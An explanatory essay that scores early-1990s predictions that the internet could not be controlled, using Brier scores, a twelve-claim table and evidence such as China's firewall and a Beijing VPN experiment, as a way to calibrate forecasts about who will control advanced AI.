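# Scoring early internet governance predictions to calibrate forecasts about who will control advanced AI

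## What early internet writers predicted, and what it means to score a prediction

In the early 1990s, as the internet was turning from a research network into a public one, some programmers, essayists and lawyers, most of them American, predicted that nobody would be able to govern it. They expected that governments would fail to censor it and that national borders would stop mattering for what people did there. They also expected intermediaries, the organisations that stand between two parties (such as publishers, shops and banks), to lose their place once the two could deal directly. These are structural claims, meaning claims about who will be able to control a technology rather than how fast it will improve or how many people will use it.

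People now make structural claims about AI, often just as confidently. Some expect models that anyone can download and run to spread power widely, while others expect a few companies or governments to hold it. If confident forecasts about control of the internet were often wrong, how much should we trust similar forecasts about AI?

People usually answer this question by analogy. Jovan Kurbalija, director of DiploFoundation, argued in CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* that a myth dating from 1996, of an internet beyond the reach of states, has carried over into AI, where companies answer for too little of the harm their products do. ECAEF's *Cyberspace at thirty* (2026), a retrospective from a free-market foundation sympathetic to the early writers, concluded that events had largely disproven their most famous manifesto. Both may be right, but one case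 is weak evidence for a forecast, and a general impression of failure doesn't show which predictions failed, which held, how sure the writers were, or whether the people who predicted central control did any better. Those things can be counted, but doing so takes some knowledge of how the network carries a message, because the predictions grew out of the engineering.

### A network without a central exchange

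Telephone calls used to pass through switching offices, and whoever controlled an office could cut the line. In 1964 Paul Baran, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, designed a network with no such hub. *First Nation in Cyberspace*, Elmer-Dewitt's December 1993 article in Time magazine, described the design for general readers. The network splits each message into small packets, each carrying the addresses of the sender and receiver. The packets travel from computer to computer in the general direction of their destination, where the receiving machine reassembles the message. If any go missing, the sender transmits them again.

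The fullest plain account from the period comes from the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Janet Reno* (1996), a challenge to a new law on indecency online. The judges explained that a message from Washington to Palo Alto might travel through Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Chicago, Denver and Salt Lake City. If that path broke, computers would automatically reroute the message through Richmond, Atlanta, Dallas and Los Angeles within seconds. The judges also found that the internet had no central storage location, control point or channel, and that no single entity could feasibly control all the information on it. They took these findings from a statement of facts that both sides had filed, including the US Department of Justice, which was defending the law. Both sides therefore accepted the technical premise behind the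 predictions.

Every machine on the network has an address, but the address need not correspond to a place. *Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996) pointed out that a server with a name ending in ".uk" might be outside the United Kingdom, and that its owner could reassign the name to a machine in another country without readers noticing. Most people reach the network through an internet provider, an organisation with a permanent connection that lets others connect through it. In 1996 providers ranged from universities and public libraries to coffee shops that charged by the hour, and with so many ways to connect, no provider seemed as central as a telephone exchange. But a provider has premises and staff, and its customers' packets pass through its equipment. That makes it a possible control point, meaning a component or organisation that many users depend on and that a government or company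 can command.

Elmer-Dewitt repeated a popular story that the network's builders wanted it to survive a nuclear war. The Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), written by some of those builders, calls this a false rumour. It explains that the RAND study considered nuclear war, but the project that became the internet did not. It also confirms that later work stressed survival after the loss of large parts of the network. The correction therefore changes the account of the builders' motive, but not the mechanism as the predictors understood it.

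### Gilmore, Barlow, and Johnson and Post

The shortest prediction is a remark by John Gilmore, a programmer and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Quote Investigator's *The Net Interprets Censorship As Damage and Routes Around It* (2021) traced it to a September 1993 book by the critic Howard Rheingold, and the Time article brought it to a mass readership that December.

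Gilmore meant his remark more narrowly than most people who have quoted it. In an interview for Giganews' *John Gilmore* (2007), he explained that he had been talking about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer received copies of messages from its neighbours. If a computer had three incoming feeds and one neighbour censored a message, the message still arrived from the other two, as it would have if that neighbour had lost power. On his website, which Quote Investigator reproduces, he added that the internet reroutes packets when a censor shuts down an entire machine, but not when the machine stays up and drops only selected material. The remark accurately described Usenet, but it became a forecast about the whole internet as others repeated it. By April 1994 Rheingold was citing it in a London newspaper as grounds for thinking that censorship of the net was becoming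 technically impossible. Gilmore did not object to the broader use, and thought the remark truer than ever if "the Net" includes the people who copy whatever someone tries to suppress.

John Perry Barlow, a former Wyoming rancher, Grateful Dead lyricist and another founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote on a larger scale. He was at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 8 February 1996, when President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. The act included the Communications Decency Act, which restricted indecent material online. Barlow believed it would punish a single vulgar word with a $250,000 fine. He wrote a reply that evening and emailed it to a few hundred friends.

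Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told the governments of the industrial world that they had no moral right to rule the people who met online, and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". The moral claim can't be scored, but the claim about enforcement is a prediction. Barlow listed seven countries, including China and the United States, that were putting up "guard posts" on the network's frontiers, and he expected the posts to work only for a short time. He also called the information industries obsolete because thought could now travel worldwide without their factories, which is close to the prediction about intermediaries. The next year, the US Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that had provoked him, on ordinary constitutional grounds that had nothing to do with packet routing.

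In *Can Anyone Rule Cyberspace?*, a paper for a 2017 conference in Liechtenstein, Barlow recalled that he had deliberately made the Declaration more optimistic than he was. He wrote that he had already feared that the internet would become the most penetrating surveillance tool ever imagined and that corporations would own its infrastructure. He may have, but he wrote about those fears long after events had confirmed many of them, and neither appears in the 1996 text. A forecaster's score has to be based on what he published at the time.

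David Johnson and David Post, two American legal scholars, made the careful version of the argument in the Stanford Law Review the same year. They gave four reasons why law follows territory: a government has power over people within its borders, acts have most of their effects nearby, the people affected have a claim to make the rules, and crossing a border gives notice that the rules have changed. They argued that none of these reasons holds on the network, where, for example, a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does. Officials were already trying to apply local law to the network; Minnesota's attorney general, for instance, claimed authority over foreign gambling sites that Minnesotans could open. Johnson and Post expected such efforts to fail because there was too much traffic for any agency to inspect and a determined user could make a connection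 appear to come from somewhere else. They thought a government that wanted to keep material out would have to either ban the network outright, and lose the trade that came with it, or impose its rules on the entire world.

Johnson and Post hedged their prediction, while Barlow did not. They wrote that, at least for countries hoping to trade with the rest of the world, attempts to control the flow of electronic information across national borders were "likely to prove futile". They also recommended that governments defer to rules that network users make for themselves, but this can't be scored because it is advice, not a prediction.

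### How the predictions fit together

*Foucault in Cyberspace* (Boyle, 1997) gives the best summary of this outlook, though as a critique. James Boyle, then a law professor at American University, observed that enthusiasts believed the internet's medium, users and content were all immune from state regulation, and had a slogan for each. The medium was immune because it had no central exchange to seize; here Boyle quoted Gilmore. Users were immune because most of them, and most of the machines, were outside any one government's territory; here he quoted Barlow's quip that in cyberspace the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, is a local ordinance. Content was immune because copying cost almost nothing and a secret could not be recalled once it was out; the slogan was the writer Stewart Brand's "information wants to be free".

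The three claims reinforce one another. If a government blocked a route, the server would still be in another country, and if it reached the server, copies would already have spread. Boyle compared the enthusiasts' view of access to a tap that could only be off or fully on, so a state could have the whole internet or none of it. The predictions sounded so certain partly because anyone who accepted all this would think a government had to overcome three separate obstacles at once. Boyle granted that Gilmore's remark was technically accurate, but he expected states to achieve much of what they wanted through private companies and technical tools.

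### Access and control

The early writers conflated access, meaning who can use a technology, with control, meaning who can deny, monitor or set the terms of other people's use. The two need separate scores. Barlow was making a prediction about access when he described a world that anyone could enter, but his dismissal of the state's methods of enforcement was a claim about control.

The optimists have a strong case on access. Elmer-Dewitt estimated that about 20 million people could reach the internet in 1993, and the Pennsylvania judges accepted an estimate of 40 million for 1996. By 2024 the figure had passed 5 billion, according to Freedom House, an American organisation that rates civil liberties around the world. Its figures on control are much less favourable to the optimists. Of those 5 billion people, 79% lived in countries where the authorities had arrested or imprisoned someone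 for posting about political, social or religious subjects, and 65% lived in countries where websites carrying such material had been blocked. These percentages count everyone in a country where this happened even once, so they show how widely governments hold these powers but give little indication of how often they affect an ordinary user.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row, with conditions worsening in 27 of 72 countries and improving in 17. Kenya had the steepest decline. During tax protests in June 2024, the authorities disconnected the internet for about seven hours and arrested hundreds of protesters. Kenyans had access before and after the shutdown, but someone else controlled that access throughout. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) covered only 38 countries, so its totals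 are hard to compare with the earlier ones. It found the year's largest decline in Iran, which joined China and Myanmar at the bottom of the ranking.

### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists worked out how to grade confidence before most other forecasters did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now bears his name. Take the probability that the forecaster stated, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the gap. The Brier score is the average of those squares over all n forecasts:

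Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. (Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also added in the error on the opposite outcome, so his published figures are double the modern ones.)

Brier's own example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurred, is therefore 0.3. Suppose a forecaster has no idea which occasions will be wet and says 30% every time. The penalty is 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the three wet occasions and 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the seven dry ones, which gives an average score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% every time gets a penalty of only 0.01 when it rains but 0.81 when it stays dry, and scores 0.57. One who misjudges the base rate and says 20% every time scores 0.22, hardly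 worse than 0.21, so even a rough base rate is useful. The real forecaster in Brier's example varied his probabilities and scored about 0.10, because he could to some extent tell which occasions would be wet.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 80% confidence come true. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today, so the Brier score is useful alongside calibration. Forecasters also can't expect to improve their Brier score by stating more confidence than they have. By his own later account, Barlow stated more confidence than he had in his 1996 predictions.

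Brier also examined a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that the stated probabilities were somewhat related to how often it rained, but that the forecaster should adjust his scale. A discount makes the same kind of adjustment to structural claims, changing a stated probability based on how similar claims have fared. Deciding which claims are similar is difficult. Forecasters use the term "reference class" for the set of past cases they judge similar enough to learn from. Rain records cover thousands of days, but the history of technology has far fewer cases, and people disagree about which of them resemble AI.

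Mitchell Kapor, whose 1993 description of the internet as "anarchy" is in Elon University's archive of early predictions, founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with Gilmore and Barlow, so their three statements are not fully independent. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, by contrast, told Elmer-Dewitt in 1993 that entrepreneurs might build a free-market internet, or that a consortium might take it over and turn it into "a giant CompuServe" (CompuServe was a commercial online service). Leaving warnings like his out of the reference class would make scepticism about decentralisation look safer than it is.

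Another advantage of rain forecasts over the internet texts is that they come with numbers and dates. Johnson and Post wrote "likely" rather than giving a probability, and Barlow expressed no doubt in public. Gilmore's sentence is in the present tense and sets no date by which anyone could call it wrong.

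## Turning slogans into claims that can be checked

Most predictions from the period are as hard to grade as Gilmore's. In 2002 a team at Elon University in North Carolina collected 244 predictions about the internet that American newspapers, magazines and books had printed between 1993 and 1995. Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet*, declined to mark any of them right or wrong because the wording of most made measurement impossible. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but calculating a success rate requires graded predictions. Many loose predictions can be tested once a reader decides what they meant, but it is hard to choose a meaning without favouring the verdict the reader already has in mind.

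### What earlier studies counted

The Elon team borrowed its method from Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist who helped pioneer the counting of themes in newspapers and propaganda. *What Next?* (Etheredge 1997) reports that one of his projects coded 19,553 editorials by hand for 416 symbols. His 1983 study of the telephone was much smaller, with 186 predictions spanning 65 years. He sorted them into four types: people will use the telephone in a certain way; people will use it in a certain way and society will change as a result; wide use will change society; and everything else. Pool thought that the best forecasters had considered the market and the engineering together, though it remained hard to pin down what set them apart. The study's main weakness for present purposes is that all its predictions concern one technology with one history, so even a larger sample of them would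 give little idea of how often such predictions come true in general.

Structural claims mostly fall into Pool's second and third types, because they concern what a technology does to society. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which is a bad sign for structural claims. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. Even the overall result may overstate the predictions' accuracy, since it counts those still "in the process of fulfilment", which have no deadline after which they can be marked wrong.

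Book and Frontani searched Lexis-Nexis, a database of news articles, for "Internet" together with "predict" or "forecast", and then for older terms such as "information superhighway". They relied mainly on the New York Times and Wired, a magazine founded in 1993 that often let enthusiasts write about themselves, and added Nicholas Negroponte's 1995 book *Being Digital* because the press cited it so often. For each prediction they recorded the speaker, the subject and Pool's type. Their coders agreed on these labels between 89% and 100% of the time, which is high, but the study did not test whether two people would agree that a prediction had come true.

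Book and Frontani judged predictions anyway. They quoted a Newsweek writer who had said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher and no computer network would change the way government works, and they declared the journalists wrong. In 2002 people could still buy a daily newspaper and schools still employed teachers, so the writer had a fair defence on at least two of his three points. Whether he was wrong on those two depends on what "replace" and "take the place of" mean, and nobody had defined those terms beforehand.

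In 2003, Elon University's researchers compiled a much bigger archive, the *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements made from 1990 to 1995 by about 1,000 people. The team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities", then searched nearly 500 publications for those names over eight months, keeping every other prediction it came across. It again left the statements ungraded, this time because it thought it was too soon to grade them. According to *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*, the team excluded anything without a clear date, and reporters may have misquoted people or taken them out of context.

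Asking experts to respond to written scenarios with a set date avoids much of the trouble over wording. Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran four surveys in which experts read short scenarios set in 2020 and said whether they agreed, so the text and date were fixed before anyone knew the outcome. Elon's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) revisits eight of the trends and draws on interviews with nine of the experts. The experts had split almost evenly on one structural claim, with 51% expecting technology firms to protect users from government interference.

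These surveys have limits. Respondents chose to take part, so their views don't represent those of experts in general, and the group changed between surveys. An expert who was 55% sure counted the same as one who was 95% sure. Some scenarios combined separate predictions, such as a worldwide interoperable network and very cheap mobile access for anyone on the globe, so a respondent who believed only one had no good answer to give. The review in 2020 was also vague. It concluded that many of the forecasts had been accurate, and that virtual reality was less mainstream than some experts had expected. But it described relations between technology firms and governments as complicated, cooperative and sometimes contentious, which would fit almost any outcome.

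### A procedure for scoring

Between them, these studies suggest five steps.

1. Choose the sources before looking at outcomes, by a rule that has nothing to do with whether they proved right.
2. Separate "will" from "should", and score only what the author said would happen.
3. Keep every condition that the author attached.
4. Fix a resolution criterion, meaning the observable fact that will decide the verdict, and a scoring date.
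5. Let two people judge independently, and publish the cases on which they disagree.

Johnson and Post predicted that efforts to control electronic information at the border were "likely to prove futile", at least for countries that want to take part in world trade. Anyone choosing sources in 2026 already knows how the internet turned out, so they have to choose texts by how prominent they were at the time. This prediction appeared in a long article in a leading law review, so it qualifies whether or not it came true.

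The second step takes more care, because the article's verbs change from page to page. Johnson and Post forecast that new rules "will emerge" online, allowed that territorial authorities "may yet learn to defer" to them, and advised that the law of sovereigns "should defer" where it has no vital interest at stake. The sentence about border controls is a forecast, but it also supported the advice, since a government that believes control is hopeless has a reason to stop trying. Such mixing was common. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) includes an excerpt from a book by Janna Quitney Anderson, who led the Elon database. She observes that people who predict the effects of a new technology often hope to profit from it, while many others hope to improve the choices society makes. Neither motive makes a forecast wrong, but a scorer can't excuse a failed "will" on the grounds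 that the author was campaigning.

The condition about global commerce rules out poor and isolated dictatorships with no public internet as counterexamples. Johnson and Post had allowed for an outright ban on the network, which they likened to a medieval lord keeping the silk trade out of his lands. A country that trades heavily with the rest of the world and still blocks what it wants would count against them. The condition should be fixed in advance, so that a defender can't later claim that a censoring country with vast trade was never really taking part in global commerce. Membership of the World Trade Organization and a place among the world's twenty largest trading countries would settle the point.

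The hardest word to test is "futile". On a strict reading of control, a block is futile if anyone can get past it, and Johnson and Post did mention the "determined seeker" who disguises his location. But they also denied that governments could have "meaningful control" over so much traffic, which suggests that they had the whole population in mind. Governments rarely need to stop every reader, so a fair criterion is whether a leading trading country has kept most of its internet users off a blocked foreign service for at least five years. If one has, the claim fails, because it is about what a trading state can do. If such blocks work only for a few weeks at a time, such as around an election, the claim partly holds. A more lenient scorer could defensibly require several countries to succeed before calling the claim a failure, provided the scorer decided on this before checking.

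Johnson and Post gave no date, so the main scoring date is 2026, thirty years after they wrote. Some verdicts depend on the year, so 2006 is used as a check.

Their "likely" also has to become a number before anyone can calculate a Brier score, and this conversion can go badly wrong. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, ran into this problem with a list of 100 forecasts by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who said that they would probably accept 90–95% of the estimates on it. They may have expected that share to come true, or they may have meant that this share had "a great likelihood" of coming true, which might be anything from 65% to 90%. Open Philanthropy judged them overconfident on either reading, but much less so on the second.

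Suppose that "likely" in Johnson and Post's claim could mean anything from 60% to 85%. If the claim failed, the Brier penalty would be 0.6² = 0.36 at the low end and 0.85² ≈ 0.72 at the high end. Because the same wording could double the penalty, it is safer to record the verdict first and treat the author's confidence as a separate estimate with a range. A failed claim also doesn't prove that the author reasoned badly. Pool liked to point out that an analyst facing three outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 should pick the third, even though it will probably be wrong.

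The last step guards against scorers who have a stake in the result. Dan Luu's review of futurists' records discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's often repeated claim that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Of 147 predictions, 115 (78%) were counted as correct, and the figure reaches 86% only if another 12 from a separate category are added. A scorer with no interest in Kurzweil's reputation might have treated those 12 differently. If there is only one scorer, publishing the criteria before the verdicts at least lets any reader act as the second.

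### Twelve claims

The table applies these steps to twelve claims, four on each of the three themes. A claim scores 1 if the fact in the last column is true on the scoring date. It scores 0.5 if only part of that fact is true, if the fact is true for some countries or users but false for many others, or if the claim is true only on a narrower reading of its author's words. Otherwise it scores 0.

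If the table names a person but no publication, the prediction is in Book and Frontani's catalogue, with three exceptions. For Gilmore's remark, the table gives the broad version that others made of it. Timothy May, one of the "cypherpunk" programmers who wanted everyone to have encryption, wrote in a manifesto circulated in 1992 that states would try to stop encryption from spreading and would fail. The journalist Frances Cairncross published *The Death of Distance* in 1997.

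| | Claim | Source | Held if, on the scoring date |
|---|---|---|---|
| | **Control** | | |
| 1 | States cannot block content and stay in world trade | Johnson and Post | No leading trading country has kept most of its users from a blocked foreign service for five years |
| 2 | The network routes ordinary users around censorship | Gilmore; Barlow | Most users in censoring countries still reach the sites their governments block |
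| 3 | States cannot keep strong encryption from the public | May | Ordinary people use encryption that their governments cannot break, including where governments object |
| 4 | Copyright becomes unenforceable | Barlow | Owners can no longer get copies removed, and most people obtain works without a licence |
| | **Borders** | | |
| 5 | States cannot apply territorial law, because users' location is unknowable | Johnson and Post; Michael Dertouzos | Websites cannot tell most visitors' countries well enough to follow different national laws |
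| 6 | States lose tax and financial regulation | Johnson and Post | Most large economies fail both to tax cross-border online sales and to enforce financial rules online |
| 7 | Distance stops mattering | Cairncross; Fred Hapgood | Distance no longer helps to predict who trades or communicates with whom |
| 8 | Online communities make their own law and states defer | Johnson and Post | Communities' own rules settle most online disputes, and courts treat the result as final |
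| | **Intermediaries** | | |
| 9 | Middlemen in commerce disappear | Most commerce forecasters in the catalogue | Most online spending goes from buyer to producer with no marketplace or retailer between them |
| 10 | Anyone can publish without a gatekeeper's consent | Daniel Max | An ordinary user can reach the public with no company able to refuse or remove the work |
| 11 | Audiences pay creators directly | Adam Curry | Most spending on music, writing and video reaches creators without a platform, label or publisher taking a share |
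| 12 | No company dominates the network | Marc Andreessen; Robert Coover | No company has more than half of worldwide use in a service that most users need, such as search |

Several of these claims are stronger than the statements they are based on. Andreessen, the co-founder of the browser company Netscape, said that "no single company will control everything", a prediction so modest that it could hardly fail. Coover was more specific. He expected many vendors, unlike in the entertainment industry, where a few networks held most of the audience. The criterion for claim 12 follows Coover, with a half mark if Andreessen was right only in the literal sense. Hapgood likewise said only that the net would "further erode the relevance of geography", while Cairncross's title was *The Death of Distance*. Barlow wrote in 1994 that intellectual property law could not be "patched, retrofitted or expanded"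 to cover digital works. Strictly, that is a prediction about lawmakers, but the claim includes enforcement because a law that doesn't fit its subject is hard to enforce.

Claim 6 is based mainly on what Johnson and Post wrote about finance. They expected banking and securities regulators to fail to impose local rules on a global market. They wrote less about tax, mainly that US customs officers had given up asking people to declare the value of what arrived by modem. Claim 8 contains a forecast that new rules would emerge but only a hope that states would defer, so it should still get some credit if only the second part failed.

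Claim 11 has the weakest sourcing. Curry, an MTV presenter, predicted that a "virtual record company" would cut out the middleman and deliver music straight to the listener's stereo. This would have eliminated the record shop, but the new company would presumably have taken the money. The wording of claims 9 and 11 has to catch cases where one intermediary replaces another, so both criteria depend on who stands between the two parties, not on whether the old shops survived.

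### Which predictions survive

The twelve claims come from texts that people printed, kept and went on quoting, so they are not a random sample of what people believed in the 1990s. Each of those stages favours bold claims over careful ones, and predictions by people without a platform never entered the record. Elon University acknowledges that Negroponte and Bill Gates are over-represented in its database because they wrote whole books of predictions.

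Selective quotation can greatly change the apparent success rate. Suppose 40 of 100 predictions came true, but later writers are twice as likely to quote a failure because failures are more entertaining. They would quote 40 successes for every 120 failures, making the success rate appear to be 25%. If they instead quoted successes twice as often to celebrate foresight, the rate would appear to be 57%. Both habits are common in writing about the early internet, so it isn't obvious whether quoted predictions make the success rate look too high or too low. Lists of slogans probably lower the apparent rate because they tend to include the most sweeping version of each idea.

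The sources are also mostly American and enthusiastic. Clark, Field and Richards (2010), in *Computer networks and the Internet*, reviewed predictions about networking from the 1940s to 1994 and found the early advocates very positive and perhaps narrow. They thought money was part of the reason, since advocates who were seeking research funding or promising commercial and national advantage had little reason to dwell on what might go wrong. A search of American newspapers from 1993 to 1995 would also miss Louis Pouzin, who was building a rival network in France and saw the politics much earlier than most. In 1976 he warned that a technical dispute over network design was really a power struggle between telephone carriers and the computer industry, and that some governments might let their carrier monopolise data processing.

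Some Americans doubted the slogans too. R. U. Sirius, editor of the magazine Mondo 2000, asked in 1992 who would control the new technology and answered, "The corporations, of course." Book and Frontani's catalogue includes Stewart Baker's prediction that foreign governments would look for ways to control the net once they understood its power, and Esther Dyson's that trusted intermediaries would take much of the money that people thought they were paying for content. These are also structural claims, and they need criteria as strict as those in the table. Dyson's forecast about where the money would go could have failed, but a prediction that governments will look for ways to control the net is nearly impossible to get wrong.

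The twelve claims are not twelve separate tests. Four of them draw on a single article, and claims 1, 5 and 6 depend heavily on its premise that a user's physical location would stay hidden or irrelevant. If websites became able to tell where their visitors were, that would weaken all three claims.

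## Scoring the claim that the internet could not be controlled

Claims 1 to 4 predicted that governments and copyright owners would lose control of what people read, say and copy online. Some people will always get past a block, but the writers often concluded from this that a government can't shape what most people see, which doesn't follow.

### Claim 1: States cannot block content and stay in world trade

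Besides leaving the network or trying to rule all of it, governments could put up filters and electronic barriers. Some authorities were already doing this, but Johnson and Post wrote that such schemes "will likely fail as well".

China took the third course. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, has exported more goods than any other country since 2009, and has more than a billion people online. Its main blocking system, known abroad as the Great Firewall, has operated since 2003 under the Ministry of Public Security. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, reported that during their research in Beijing it blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, and 9 of the 20 most visited news sites. The system has blocked Twitter since 2009.

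The volume of traffic mattered less than Johnson and Post expected, because a filter doesn't have to read a message to stop it. Traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a few gateways. Equipment there compares each request with lists of forbidden addresses and site names, and if it finds a match it can discard the packets, give a false answer about where the site is, or break the connection. Barlow (2000) had already recognised in *Censorship 2000* that whoever controls the only channel in and out of an area can filter it. A government can also create such a channel. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every internet provider to send its international traffic through one nationalised company, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of Freedom House's 2026 survey.

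China filters internet traffic at its border and also makes domestic internet providers and platforms legally responsible for what they carry. IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026) describes this combination. Chinese companies have offices, staff and a business to lose, so they filter keywords and delete posts themselves. The border filter sends users to these companies by blocking their foreign rivals. Chen and Yang noted that in 2017 all ten of the most visited websites in China were domestic, compared with five in Taiwan, four in Hong Kong and three in South Korea.

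Trade survives because people can get around the controls, and the government seems content to let them. Many people in China have used virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic and route it through a computer elsewhere. The government disrupts some of these services during the annual session of the National People's Congress, so it evidently could disrupt them more often. Chen and Yang presumed that it held back because businesses, especially foreign ones, needed the connections.

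Claim 1 had therefore failed by 2026 and scores 0. It scores 0.5 for 2006 because China had blocked some foreign news sites since the 1990s, but its firewall was only three years old and most big foreign services still worked there.

Johnson and Post denied that governments could have meaningful control, and China has had it for well over a decade. The leaks, and even China's unwillingness to seal its border, would support only a narrower claim than theirs. For a scorer who requires several counterexamples, a better defence is that China is one country with unusual resources. Russia may soon provide another counterexample, although its blocks on Facebook and Instagram began in March 2022 and will not have lasted five years until 2027.

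Other governments can also buy this technology, so they no longer have to build a system from scratch. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes a September 2025 leak of 600 gigabytes of documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese firm that sells firewall technology to foreign governments. InterSecLab, a research group, identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar among Geedge's clients. These countries don't affect the verdict because none is a leading trading country, and a contract doesn't prove that a system works as well abroad as in China.

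### Claim 2: The network routes ordinary users around censorship

In its broad form, Gilmore's remark relies on packets being able to take another path and on people being able to copy whatever a censor removes. Copying worked well in the 1990s. When Germany banned the magazine Radikal from sites within its borders, copies appeared on foreign sites faster than any German provider could have blocked them. Barlow told that story in a 2000 essay that opened with Gilmore's remark, but he also wrote that he was no longer certain he believed the remark. He thought it held only as long as packets could travel by many unfiltered routes, and companies and governments were closing those routes.

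Both mechanisms also depend on people wanting what the censor hides. Yuyu Chen of Peking University and David Yang, then at Stanford, tested whether they do by giving students a way past the firewall. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most of them at one that is among the country's most selective and liberal. They set aside the 331 who already used such tools and randomly gave two-thirds of the others 18 months of free access to a fast service that normally cost $25 a month. The rest stayed behind the firewall as a control group. A random two-thirds were also encouraged to read foreign news. They first received four newsletters about blocked news outlets, then four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

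Only 53% of the students with access but no encouragement ever switched the service on, despite six reminders. By contrast, 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video site activated it within a week. About 14% of those who switched on the uncensored service soon stopped using it, and fewer than 5% of the remaining 86% regularly visited foreign news sites. So at most two or three in every hundred students who received free, uncensored access became regular readers of foreign news (0.53 × 0.86 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02).

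Encouragement changed this, and students with access spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times site during the paid quizzes. After the payments stopped, they still spent about 4.4 minutes a week more than students who had received access alone. About 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep the service when the experiment ended. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, the newly exposed students reported 21.3% less trust in the Chinese government and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. But they didn't pass on much of what they learned. When a student read about a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

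Chen and Yang, whose study appeared in the American Economic Review in 2019, concluded from a simple model that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people got uncensored access, though the model also implied that it could be fragile if every student received the encouragement as well. Their subjects were young, educated and mostly from an elite university. This probably makes the low take-up more significant, since other Chinese users had less English and less money for such tools. The students knew that the service logged their browsing, which may have put some of them off political news. Fear seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of those who used the service visited pornographic sites on it, and a small payment was enough to get them to read the news.

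In Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, explained why a leaky system can work so well. She distinguished censorship by fear from two quieter methods. "Friction" makes material slow or awkward to reach, for example by blocking a site or moving it down the search results. "Flooding" buries it under distracting posts. Most internet users are impatient, so a small difference in effort can greatly change what they read, and many never notice the censorship.

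Friction works badly when it interrupts a habit. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. About half of those who had been posting from the mainland kept posting, many by getting past the firewall for the first time. Some then went on to use Twitter and read political pages that had been blocked for years. In APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts calls people's willingness to make this effort in a crisis the "Achilles heel of friction."

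China may now also be using fear of punishment to control internet use. When Chen and Yang wrote, they knew of no charges against anyone merely for visiting a blocked site. In November 2026, China Digital Times examined tenders for university monitoring systems in its weekly bulletin, *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026). The systems would identify users by name, build profiles of them, see through encryption and keep evidence for punishment. China Digital Times judged that enforcement seemed to be moving from blocking users to catching them. The tenders describe what the buyers want, and the systems may not deliver it.

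#### What shutdown counts measure

Some governments shut off the internet altogether. Rosson and Anthonio, in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026), a report from the campaign group Access Now, documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflicts accounted for 125 of the 2025 shutdowns. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, while China had only two.

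A count of shutdowns gives a brief cut in one district the same weight as a national block that lasts all year, so those figures don't show that India controls its internet more tightly than China does. Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) also ranked India first by number of shutdowns, almost all of them regional, but China first by number of days, because of a single case that had never ended. Neither measure shows how many people lost access or how many found another way online. Access Now relies partly on news reports and personal accounts, so it misses some shutdowns, and a rise of 3% in a year could reflect better reporting. A deliberate cut can also be hard to tell from a power or equipment failure.

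Freedom House's scores are broader, with 21 questions that also cover topics such as arrests and surveillance. In the 2026 edition, conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in 8. But the scores are expert ratings of how free people are online, so a country's score can fall because of arrests while its blocks remain easy to evade.

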